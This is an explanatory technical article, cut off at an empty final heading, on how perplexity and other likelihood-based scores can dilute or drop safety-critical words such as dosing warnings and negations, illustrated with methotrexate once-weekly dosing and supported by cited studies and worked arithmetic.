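# When Likelihood-Based Scores Miss Rare but Safety-Critical Content in Language Model Outputs

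## What likelihood scores measure and what counts as safety-critical

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text before it. A chat assistant writes by repeatedly picking a probable next piece and adding it to the text. Engineers also use these probabilities as a measure of quality that takes little compute. They use them to drop improbable documents from training data, block improbable words while a model generates text, shorten long prompts by cutting predictable words, and rank finished answers. A likelihood-based score is any score calculated from these probabilities.

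Likelihood-based scores may undervalue safety-critical content, meaning words whose loss or change could lead a reader or a system to serious harm. A probability measures how well words fit the patterns a model has learned. It doesn't measure the consequences of omitting those words, such as harm to a patient.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, a drug that doctors prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis, and gets this answer:

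> For arthritis, you take methotrexate once a week, never daily. A weekly dose may be 15 mg. Taking it more often can kill you. I can't tell you what your own dose should be, but the doctor who prescribed it can.

The third sentence is a warning. "May" is a hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain. "15 mg" and "once a week" make up the dose, and "never" is a negation. The last sentence is a refusal because the model declines part of the request.

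The European Medicines Agency, in *New measures to avoid potentially fatal dosing errors with methotrexate* (2019), says that patients with inflammatory diseases must take the drug only once a week and that some who took it more often have died. The UK regulator, the MHRA, in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), counted 11 UK reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020. A case report, *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis*, cites a study of Danish registers that found 173 methotrexate errors, 31% of them daily use, and nine deaths. Nobody knows the true rate of the error, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Labeling Change*. Some cancer regimens do call for daily methotrexate, which matters for a language model because "methotrexate" and "daily" correctly appear together in part of the medical literature.

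### The basic scores

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Write a text as $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The model gives each token a probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything that comes before it, including the patient's question. To keep the numbers small, cut the dosing instruction to three tokens, "weekly never daily", and suppose that a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.8. (These figures are invented.)

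The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more expected:

$$\ell_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, "weekly" gets −0.693, "never" gets −3.912 and "daily" gets −0.223.

Surprisal, also called self-information, is the same number with the sign turned round:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

"Never" has a surprisal of 3.912, or 5.64 bits if the logarithm has base 2.

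The summed score adds up the log-probabilities, which gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole text:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here −0.693 − 3.912 − 0.223 = −4.828, the logarithm of 0.008.

The length-averaged score divides that sum by the number of tokens:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{S}{n}$$

For the three tokens it is −4.828 / 3 = −1.609.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

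$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{-\bar{S}}$$

The perplexity is $e^{1.609} = 5$. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step equaled that of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

Perplexity and the length-averaged score hold the same information, so for a given model they rank texts identically, with low perplexity matching a high average. The summed score, by contrast, can only fall or stay the same with each added token. "Weekly" on its own scores −0.693 against −4.828 for the full instruction, so ranking by sums would put the version without the negation first. Averaging also favours the short version here, and in a long answer it reduces the effect of one improbable word on the score by averaging it with all the others.

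### Frequency, probability and importance

A word's frequency, probability and importance are easy to confuse. Frequency is how often the word occurs in a large body of text, regardless of context. Probability is the likelihood a model assigns to the word at a particular position. Importance, for safety, is how much harm would follow if the word were removed or changed. Researchers sometimes use one of these as a stand-in for another. For example, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) refers to perplexity "as a proxy for frequency" in its discussion of why some prompts work better than others. That may be reasonable for whole prompts, but the rough judgements below suggest that it doesn't work for single words in the methotrexate answer.

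| Words in the answer | Frequency overall | Probability at that spot | Harm if lost or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | Very common | Often low, since the instruction could stop at "once a week" | Possibly fatal |
| "may" | Very common | Middling; "is usually" fits as well | Modest here |
| "15" | An ordinary number | Perhaps a near tie with "10" or "20" | A wrong dose |
| "I can't" | Very common | Can be close to certain in a chat model with a habit of declining | Depends on the request |
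| "methotrexate" | Rare | High, because the question has just named it | Serious if another drug takes its place |

Of probability, frequency and importance, only probability enters a likelihood-based score directly. Frequency affects the score indirectly, because a model learns its probabilities from something like counts of its training text. Importance affects it only to the extent that writers happened to make important things predictable.

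Importance is also harder to define than it looks. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, count a negation as important if removing it changes the correct answer to the task. Of the negations they examined, 97.7% were unimportant in QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and 45.1% were unimportant in CommonsenseQA, another such dataset. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained on these datasets, scored 0.92 on QNLI items with unimportant negations and 0.67 on items with important ones (on a scale where 1 is perfect). The lower score is a failure of comprehension and involves no likelihood filter, but the study shows how a dataset can contain many negations and few that a model needs to process to answer correctly.

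The "never daily" in the methotrexate answer protects some patients, even though it logically repeats what they have already been told. The same test counts it as unimportant, because without it the answer to "how often?" is still once a week. *Poor communication by health care professionals may lead to life-threatening complications* describes a 50-year-old woman whose rheumatologist prescribed 15 mg once weekly. Neither the rheumatologist nor the pharmacist stressed the weekly schedule. She took 15 mg every day for 11 days and was hospitalised with vomiting, mouth ulcers and a white blood cell count of 2,400 per microlitre, where the normal minimum is 4,000. The MHRA therefore asks prescribers to say specifically that the drug is not for daily use.

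### How rare the content is

Negation is common in general English. This contradicts the first part of the usual intuition, which is that warnings, hedges and similar language are rare in text and that models therefore give them low probability. Hossain and colleagues report negation in 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences from reviews, conversations and books, using a broad definition that includes words such as "careless" and "avoid". It was scarcer in seven of the eight datasets they studied, at 0.8% to 16% of sentences. So where negation is scarce, part of the reason is how people assemble datasets for training and testing.

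Uncertainty is also common in scientific medical writing. *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish* cites earlier counts in which 12% of sentences in Medline abstracts were uncertain and 20% contained a negation. It also reports uncertain findings in 18% of sentences in BioScope. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues marked negation and speculation by hand in this collection of more than 20,000 biomedical sentences (*The BioScope corpus*, 2008).

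Hedges are less common in the data that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched several datasets in which people had picked the better of two texts. Expressions of doubt, which they call weakeners, appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, or strengtheners, appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, took 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more strengtheners than weakeners in three of them. Neither balance seems to hold generally, because the two teams used different word lists and data, and most of the markers in three of Ulmer's four datasets were neutral or ambiguous.

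Ulmer and colleagues also compared how often commercial models use particular markers with how often those markers occur in news, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books. The frequency rankings agreed moderately, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is consistent with models reproducing the hedging patterns of their training text, although the team could not confirm that any of these collections were in the models' training data.

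Models' default outputs can contain far fewer markers of certainty or doubt than their training data. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, and only 5% of the answers included any such marker. Explicit instructions to express confidence raised the share to 65%, which shows that the models were able to produce these markers.

Medical disclaimers seem to be the best evidence that safety-critical content is rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released since 2022 each of 500 patient questions three times and searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Across all years, the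 rate was lowest, at 2.5%, for questions about medication safety and drug interactions, the category that the methotrexate question falls under. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 average includes Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which reached 57.2%.

However, the measured rate of disclaimers depends heavily on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They collected 908 answers from four models to 227 real patient queries, and 97% of the answers told the patient to consult a professional. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Both studies tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and xAI's Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to medical questions, whereas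 Reis and colleagues rated 89% of its answers as explicit or urgent referrals. Some of this gap may come from the questions, because Reis and colleagues kept only patients with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom "see a doctor" is the natural reply. Still, the definition probably accounts for most of a gap that large.

Later counts that use a broad definition are also high, with one exception. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on back pain in November 2025 and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions. They found disclaimers in only 28% of answers when the question came with a medical image, though this result is based on 50 answers to five deliberately difficult cases.

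Counting phrases can also mislead. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, instructed three open models to use wording such as "might indicate" and "possibly" with anxious parents. Between 91% and 100% of the answers referred the parent to a professional, yet the automatic count was only 0.04 to 0.22 hedging phrases per answer. The paper's examples of counted phrases are "I am not a doctor", "cannot diagnose" and "should consult", not the wording the models were told to use. The low count may therefore be due more to the phrase list than to a lack of hedging in the answers.

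Safety-critical text therefore can't be assumed to be rare. By 2025, explicit statements that the model is not a doctor had nearly vanished, but referrals to a doctor had become standard. A referral that appears in 97% of a model's answers to such questions is highly probable for that model, so a score that rewards likely text should preserve it. The decline in disclaimers also doesn't show that a likelihood score removed them. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot trace the decline to any design change because developers do not publish how these safety features operate.

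### What likelihood gets right, and three ways to use it

Likelihood became popular because it works well for much of what people want from text. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, checking whether the sensible one had the higher summed log-probability. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right in 93% to 97% of pairs when the other sentence was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") and in 91% to 93% when it was merely odd ("The actor won the battle"). Asking the models which sentence was plausible was much less reliable, and two of the three did no better than chance. The paper also cites earlier work by Hu and Levy, in which direct probabilities measured models' knowledge of grammar and meaning better, on average, than prompted answers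 did. A score that catches garbled text also has some safety value, because a warning has to be readable to protect anyone.

Accuracy was lowest, between 71% and 82%, for pairs in which two people swap roles and both versions could happen, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. "Weekly, never daily" and "daily, never weekly" seem to be such a pair, since both are possible instructions and which one is right depends only on the patient's disease. Kauf and colleagues also warn that log-probabilities shift with word frequency, length and the way a model splits text into tokens. Their paired design controls for much of this, but a filter that compares unrelated documents does not.

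How a score affects the methotrexate answer depends on whether the system keeps likely or unlikely text. Perplexity filters on training data keep likely text, as do rankings by summed or averaged score and truncation rules, which forbid the less probable tokens at each step of generation. These methods may remove the improbable "never" but will probably keep a stock refusal.

Some tools for shortening prompts keep surprising text instead, assuming that a model can guess the rest. Such a tool would probably keep "never", at 5.64 bits, but it might cut the refusal. It might also cut "daily", which was easy to predict after "never". Without "daily", the instruction would read "weekly never".

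A reward model is trained on people's preference judgements to score responses, and an LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare other models' outputs. Neither of these learned graders needs to compute the probability of the answer it grades. Both are usually built from language models, though, and may favour likely text as a result. Lower scores for hedged answers would not be enough to show this, because the grader could have learned to penalise hedging from annotators who dislike it.

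## How a critical word gets lost in the arithmetic

The arithmetic behind a likelihood-based score can obscure a critical word even when the model's probabilities are reasonable. The worked examples below use invented numbers, but figures from named studies are real.

### Dilution

An answer about methotrexate with 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.5 has a perplexity of 1.649. Changing "weekly" to "daily" in that answer could be fatal to a patient who follows it. If "weekly" has a log-probability of −0.5, "daily" has one of −1.5, and the other tokens keep their scores, the sum falls from −100 to −101, the average falls to −0.505, and the perplexity rises by only half a percent, to 1.657.

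Changing one token's log-probability by $d$ in a text of $n$ tokens changes the average by $d/n$. A harmless but odd synonym elsewhere in the answer, with a log-probability of −2.5 instead of −0.5, would lower the average by 0.01. This is twice the effect of the wrong schedule.

If a system compares two answers that differ only in this word, the one with "weekly" still scores better, however small the margin. Dilution is a problem when the system compares the score with a fixed cutoff, or when the candidates also differ in many other ways. For example, a filter that rejects text with a perplexity above 1.7 would accept both versions.

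*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution in real text. A common way to choose training examples for reasoning models is to keep the worked solutions with the highest average log-probability. Among 16,000 solutions to maths problems, this rule favoured those with longer reasoning steps, because the first token of each step, often "But" or "Wait", had a low probability under the scoring model, and longer steps diluted its effect on the average. One eight-token step opened with "But" at a log-probability of −6.69 and averaged −2.15, while a 67-token step opened with the same word at −5.48 and averaged −0.41. The first token contributed 0.84 to the size of the average in the short step and 0.08 in the long one.

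Wang and colleagues tried two remedies: leaving first tokens out of the average, and estimating their effect and subtracting it. Models trained on the resulting selections were on average about 6% and 9% more accurate, respectively, than models trained with the best earlier method of this kind. Leaving out first tokens seems risky outside maths, though, because a sentence in a medical answer may begin with "Never", and the score would not include that word.

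### A proof that perplexity can miss an error

Dilution can hide an error almost completely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, which process text from left to right.

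The proof relies on a theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that, if two prompts of equal length with the same last token differ in at most that fraction of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt, so one changed token in a long enough prompt barely affects the prediction. The theorem requires "compact" position encodings, meaning that the numbers representing each token's position stay within fixed bounds. The widely used sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this condition, but some others don't.

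The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose that the model can copy every initial stretch of some endless string, and that it always gives the correct bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin. Call the first $N$ bits of this string A.
2. Flip one bit of A to make string B. If $N$ is greater than $1/\delta$, the two prompts are close enough for the theorem to apply.
3. When the model receives B, each bit of A therefore still has a probability above one half. The proof assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always emits the most probable token. So the model outputs A and gets the flipped bit wrong.
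4. The log-perplexity of B is the average of $N$ surprisals. All but one are nearly the same as for A. The flipped bit may have a high surprisal, but the proof assumes that log-probabilities never fall below some floor, so the contribution of this one bit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

If the model copies A with near certainty, the log-perplexity of A is close to zero. The log-perplexity of B is also close to zero, even though the model fails to copy B. For example, suppose the model gives each correctly predicted bit a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit a probability of 0.001. The log-perplexity of A is then 0.0010, while that of B is 0.0079 at 1,000 bits and 0.0017 at 10,000 bits.

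To test the result, Veličković and colleagues used a string of zeros as A and the same string with a final 1 as B. They ran both through a small transformer they had trained to copy and through Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. As the strings grew, the probability of copying B correctly fell sharply, while B's log-perplexity approached A's. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn before the string was complete.

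The conclusion is weaker when a model samples its tokens at random. If the model gets each bit of A wrong with probability at most $\gamma$, the chance of any error in copying A is at most $N\gamma$. When $N\gamma$ is small and the string is long enough for the theorem to apply at every step, the model will probably output A when it should output B. When $N\gamma$ is large, the model can't copy A reliably either.

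The proof doesn't establish how long a text must be before a particular model misses a changed word, but Pasten and colleagues provide some evidence at practical lengths. They gave models two versions of each of 100 Python functions, one with a syntax error made by changing a single token, and asked whether the code would compile. Meta's Llama 3 8B reacted to the change in 21% of pairs, and Microsoft's Phi-4 reacted in none. Larger versions of Gemma 3 were more sensitive than smaller ones, so these results may be a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Step-by-step reasoning may also avoid the limit, because the theorem covers only a fixed number of reasoning steps. Still, it seems possible that a model copying a long leaflet could replace one unusual dosing instruction with the usual one, and that its perplexity on the leaflet would barely reflect the mistake.

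In short outputs, a single confident error has the opposite effect and can dominate the score. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always gives its choice a probability of $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.9 has a log-perplexity of 0.325, where lower is better. Another that is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 gets 0.346, so choosing by perplexity would select the less accurate model. A similar problem appeared in an experiment with a transformer trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of up to 16 bits, the length used in training, lower perplexity closely tracked higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings, the most accurate saved version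 of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

### Omission

A score may also rank an answer higher because it has no warning. Take the 200-token answer at −0.5 per token and add a 20-token warning at the end. A specific, unusual warning might average −1.0 per token, and a stock warning −0.1.

| Version | Tokens | Sum | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 200 | −100 | −0.500 | 1.649 |
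| Unusual warning | 220 | −120 | −0.545 | 1.725 |
| Stock warning | 220 | −102 | −0.464 | 1.590 |

The sum ranks the answer without a warning first. The average ranks the stock warning first and the unusual one last. If an answer has $n$ tokens with an average of $a$, and the warning has $m$ tokens with an average of $w$, adding the warning changes the sum by $mw$ and the average by

$$\frac{m(w-a)}{n+m}$$

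A warning therefore lowers the average only when it is less predictable, per token, than the rest of the answer. Averaging could favour "consult your doctor" over an explanation of why this drug is dangerous if taken daily, even though the explanation is probably more useful.

These sums leave out the end-of-text marker, the token a model produces to stop writing, and including it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the model usually adds some kind of warning and stops without one only 5% of the time. Stopping early then has a log-probability of −3.0, which lowers the score of the answer without a warning to −103. The version with the stock warning stays near −102 if the model almost always stops after it, so it now ranks higher. In general, the version with a warning scores higher when the model is less likely to stop at once than to write that exact warning and then stop. An unusual warning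 rarely meets this condition, because its exact wording, at −20 in total, has a probability of about two in a billion.

Many systems divide the sum by $n^\lambda$, a compromise between the sum and the average. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the sum and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the average. In the table's example, which ignores the end marker, the stock warning scores higher than the answer without a warning once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.21. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ for fluency may therefore change which answers keep their warnings.

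*LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both length biases in recommender systems that suggest a product by generating its title. With summed scores, the systems recommended short titles too often, and dividing by length shifted the bias to long ones. Long titles contain many tokens that are almost certain once the title has begun, much like the tokens of a stock warning, and these raise the average. Li and colleagues instead added up the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step, as a measure of how much choice the model had, and divided by that. Together with a change to how the model weighs its input, this improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 16.8% on average. The correction wouldn't transfer directly to a chatbot, because no catalogue restricts what a chatbot can write. The number of permitted tokens is therefore the same at every step, and the correction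 becomes ordinary division by length.

Averages also depend on how a model splits words into tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "only" in two but keeps "even" whole, which affects the comparison for reasons unrelated to grammar. The same could happen with drug names, since a rare name may split into several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict after the first.

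### Split phrasings

A model can word a warning in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on answers with a warning, spread evenly over six wordings, and 40% on one answer without a warning. A system that samples at random would include a warning 60% of the time, but a system that picks the single most likely answer would never include one, because each answer with a warning has only a 10% probability.

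*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" can compete for the same probability, so if only one of them is an option, the other takes probability away from it. The paper's remedy adjusts each option's score for how likely that option is in that kind of task, regardless of the question, so that an option doesn't lose just because its wording is uncommon.

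*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of every wording of an option minus the probability of the listed wording, summed over all options. It also shows that the competition is harmless if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the list contains one of the six warnings and the answer without a warning, the other five warnings hold 50% of the probability and the gap is only 30 percentage points, so the condition fails, and the competition does change the result.

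A more direct remedy is to group answers by meaning and add up their probabilities, as *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) describes. Grouping would restore the warning's 60%, but it requires a reliable way to decide which texts mean the same thing, which is hard for warnings. "Never take this daily" and "follow the dosing schedule" may end up in one group even though only the first mentions the dangerous mistake.

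Splitting also matters when a system sharpens the distribution before sampling, which means moving probability from less likely to more likely answers. Squaring every probability in the example gives 0.01 for each warning and 0.16 for the other answer. After dividing by the total of 0.22 so that the probabilities add up to one, the six warnings together hold 27%, down from 60%.

### When sharpening removes warnings

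Squaring is one case of a general operation. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of a complete answer $s$. Sharpening with exponent $\alpha$ gives

$$p_\alpha(s) = \frac{p(s)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_{s} p(s)^\alpha$$

An exponent of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and larger exponents concentrate probability on the likeliest answers. Let $f(s)$ equal 1 if an answer contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected value of $f$ is the share of answers with a warning. To see how this share changes, first differentiate the probability of one answer:

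$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(s) = p_\alpha(s)\left(\log p(s) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\log p]\right)$$

Sharpening raises the probability of an answer if its log-probability is above the current average and lowers it otherwise. Multiplying by $f(s)$ and adding up over all answers gives the identity in Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, a study that also tests how likelihood relates to correctness:

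$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\left(f, \log p\right)$$

For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a warning, the covariance is $q(1-q)$ times the difference between the average log-probability of answers with the feature and that of answers without it, where $q$ is the share of answers that have it. Sharpening reduces the share of warnings only when this difference is negative. In the example the difference is $\log 0.1 - \log 0.4 = -1.386$, so the share initially falls at a rate of 0.33 per unit of $\alpha$.

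The same arithmetic can also give a warning more weight. Suppose one answer with a stock warning has 60% of the probability, and four equally likely answers without one share the other 40%. Squaring the probabilities then raises the share of answers with a warning from 60% to 90%. When warnings vary in wording, the covariance seems more likely to be negative, because they make answers longer and split the probability among different versions. For a chat model's standard refusal, it is more likely to be positive.

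The sign of the covariance can also change as sharpening proceeds. Suppose that one warning has a probability of 30%, thirty other warnings have 1% each, and four answers without a warning have 10% each. The covariance is negative at first, and the share of warnings falls from 60% to about 58%. The share then rises to 70% at an exponent of 2, because the leading warning is the most likely answer. Measuring the covariance at one setting therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of strong sharpening.

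Lowering the temperature $T$, the usual way to make a model's output more predictable, raises the probabilities of individual tokens to the power $1/T$ and renormalises them at every step. This differs from sharpening the distribution over complete answers. Zenn and Geiping prove that no single temperature generally reproduces that kind of sharpening.

This difference can determine whether most answers include a warning. If the six equally likely warnings all begin with "Never", the model continues with "Never" after the main answer with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.36 and 0.16, so the share of answers with a warning rises from 60% to 69%. Sharpening complete answers with the same exponent lowers it to 27%. If the six warnings began with six different words, the temperature change would also lower it to 27%.

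### When a score keeps surprising words

*Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) argues for keeping only surprising tokens on the grounds that removing predictable ones has relatively little effect on how well a model understands the text. That reasoning can fail when a predictable word is critical.

Suppose a leaflet has repeated "do not take this medicine daily" several times. By the last repetition, the model might give "not" a probability of 0.97, or a surprisal of 0.04 bits. A rule that cuts every token below 0.1 bits would remove "not" and could leave "do take this medicine daily".

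The word was predictable from the text before it, but the rule may have shortened that text too. The model that receives the result then has fewer clues for restoring the word. The sentence is still grammatical without "not", so the model also has no sign that anything is missing, a risk that cutting a predictable "the" doesn't carry.

If a pipeline ranks answers by likelihood and then compresses the ones it keeps, the ranking could discard answers with unusual warnings, and the compression could remove the predictable words from the stock warnings that remain.

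### Why likelihood ignores harm

None of these scores has a term for harm, because the probabilities come from training that minimises the model's average surprisal on existing text. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this objective also has no term for truth or the state of the world. The standard objective gives an error on "weekly" the same weight as an equally large error on "the".

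Harm can affect the probabilities indirectly, through the rewards used in later training, but only as far as those rewards reflect harm. After the initial training, developers often adjust a model to produce responses that earn a higher reward. In the formulation that Aboulalaâ describes, the ideal model gives each response its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ limits how far the model may move from the original. If the reward favours warnings, they become more probable, and a likelihood score is then more likely to preserve them.

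Picking the most likely output also involves an assumption about the cost of errors. Treat the model's probabilities as the chances that each possible answer $y'$ is the right one, and let $C(y,y')$ be the cost of giving $y$ when $y'$ is right. The best choice has the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \sum_{y'} p(y')\,C(y,y')$$

If a correct answer has a loss of 0 and every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss of giving $y$ is $1 - p(y)$, so the most likely answer is the best choice. This rule treats even a paraphrase as a complete error. If the right answer is "once a week", then "weekly" and "daily" both have a loss of 1.

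When some errors do more harm than others, the most likely answer may be a bad choice. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of not needing a warning, an unnecessary warning does 1 unit of harm, and omitting a needed one does 100. Leaving the warning out has an expected harm of 10, compared with 0.9 for including it. Unequal harms don't always change the best choice, but we can't tell whether they do from the probabilities alone.

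Minimum Bayes risk decoding drops the assumption that all errors are equally bad. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe it as choosing the candidate output with the lowest expected error, and report reliable improvements on a wide range of tasks. It needs a utility function, which measures how good one answer would be if another were ideal. In the example with six wordings, if the utility were 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others, each warning would have an expected utility of 0.6 and the answer without one would have 0.4, so the method would choose a warning.

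In practice, the utility usually measures how similar two texts are. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that this can favour a compromise between different kinds of answer over the best answer of any one kind. In one example, a customer-service model had to give either steps for fixing a router or a draft email asking for a replacement, but the standard method picked an answer that mixed the two. In sets of candidate answers that the researchers built to fall into distinct groups, two common similarity measures selected the best representative of a group in only 36% and 48% of cases.

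Similarity could also be a poor guide to harm. "Take it weekly" and "take it daily" differ by one word, so a general similarity measure may rate them as close even though confusing them can kill a patient. Minimum Bayes risk decoding accounts for that danger only if the utility function penalizes such errors.

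## Filtering training data by perplexity

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, much of it from the web, and then on a smaller set of example answers called tuning data. Web text contains spam, broken pages and lists of keywords, so developers filter it before training. They can score each document by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well, and discard documents outside a chosen range.

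The filter keeps or discards whole documents. Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a document, so one unusual warning barely changes the perplexity of a long leaflet, and whether the filter keeps the warning depends on the rest of the leaflet. Documents that are unusual throughout, such as tables of drug doses, seem more likely to be discarded.

### Choosing which documents to keep

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, set out the procedure step by step:

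1. Split the data at random into two parts and train a small reference model on one of them.
2. Compute the reference model's perplexity on each document in the other part.
3. Rank those documents by perplexity and choose a fraction $r$ to keep.
4. Keep one band of the ranking. "Low" selection keeps the documents from percentile 0 to $r$, "medium" selection those from $0.5 - r/2$ to $0.5 + r/2$, and "high" selection those from $1 - r$ to 1.
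5. Train the final model on the documents that remain.

Early web-crawl filters favoured low perplexity. CCNet, a pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues published in 2020, scored pages with a model that predicts each word from the previous four. They trained that model on Wikipedia, so low perplexity meant a page resembled Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gives CCNet's cutoffs as the 33.3rd or 66.7th percentile.

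If the reference model is trained on the same mix of text as the documents, perplexity is closer to a measure of difficulty. It may then make sense to discard very predictable documents, because the final model would learn little from them. Marion and colleagues compared several measures of difficulty in 2023 and concluded that perplexity was the best for pruning.

Ankner and colleagues found that the best perplexity band depends on the data mix. Keeping the high-perplexity half worked best on the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text in which general web pages make up only 16%. Keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma, which is 81% web pages. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the average score of 3-billion-parameter models over 33 question-answering tasks rose from 18.6 to 20.7 on the Pile and from 19.2 to 19.8 on Dolma. A band that raised scores on one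 dataset could lower them on the other. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four of the main comparisons.

### Current cutoffs

Some developers now use a fixed perplexity cutoff. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a family of Chinese legal models on about 100 billion tokens of statutes, judgments, textbooks, legal consultations and general text. They discarded every document with a perplexity above 30 under Qwen-3-4B-base, a small open model, whatever its source, because, they said, such documents were often noisy or a poor match for the training objectives. The second fault could also apply to a valuable document in an uncommon format.

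Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, filtered by percentile, discarding the 5% of code examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. They scored the examples with the model they were about to tune, so each of their two base models had its own training set. Percentile cutoffs avoid the problem that a perplexity of 30 means different things under different models, but these cutoffs discard a tenth of the data however clean it is.

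### A cutoff applied to dosage tables

Suppose that the logarithm of perplexity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that its mean is 3.0 for general text and 3.6 for dosage tables. (These figures are invented.) A typical perplexity is then about 20 for general text and 37 for the tables. A cutoff at 30 keeps documents with a log-perplexity below $\ln 30 = 3.401$, so the share that survives is

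$$\Phi\left(\frac{3.401 - \mu}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For general text $z$ is 0.80, and the filter keeps 79%. For dosage tables $z$ is −0.40, and it keeps 35%. If tables made up 1% of the documents before filtering, they would make up 0.44% afterwards.

The outcome for the same tables varies a great deal with the rule:

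| Rule | General text kept | Dosage tables kept |
|---|---|---|
| Discard above perplexity 30 | 79% | 35% |
| Discard the top and bottom 5% | 90% | 68% |
| Keep the low-perplexity half | 50% | 12% |
| Keep the middle half | 50% | 27% |
| Keep the high-perplexity half | 50% | 88% |

The example assumes that the tables are less predictable than general text, which may be wrong. Many dosage tables repeat the same columns and units, so a model trained on enough of them could predict them easily. Keeping the high-perplexity half would then remove a larger share of the tables than of the general text.

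### What perplexity filters remove

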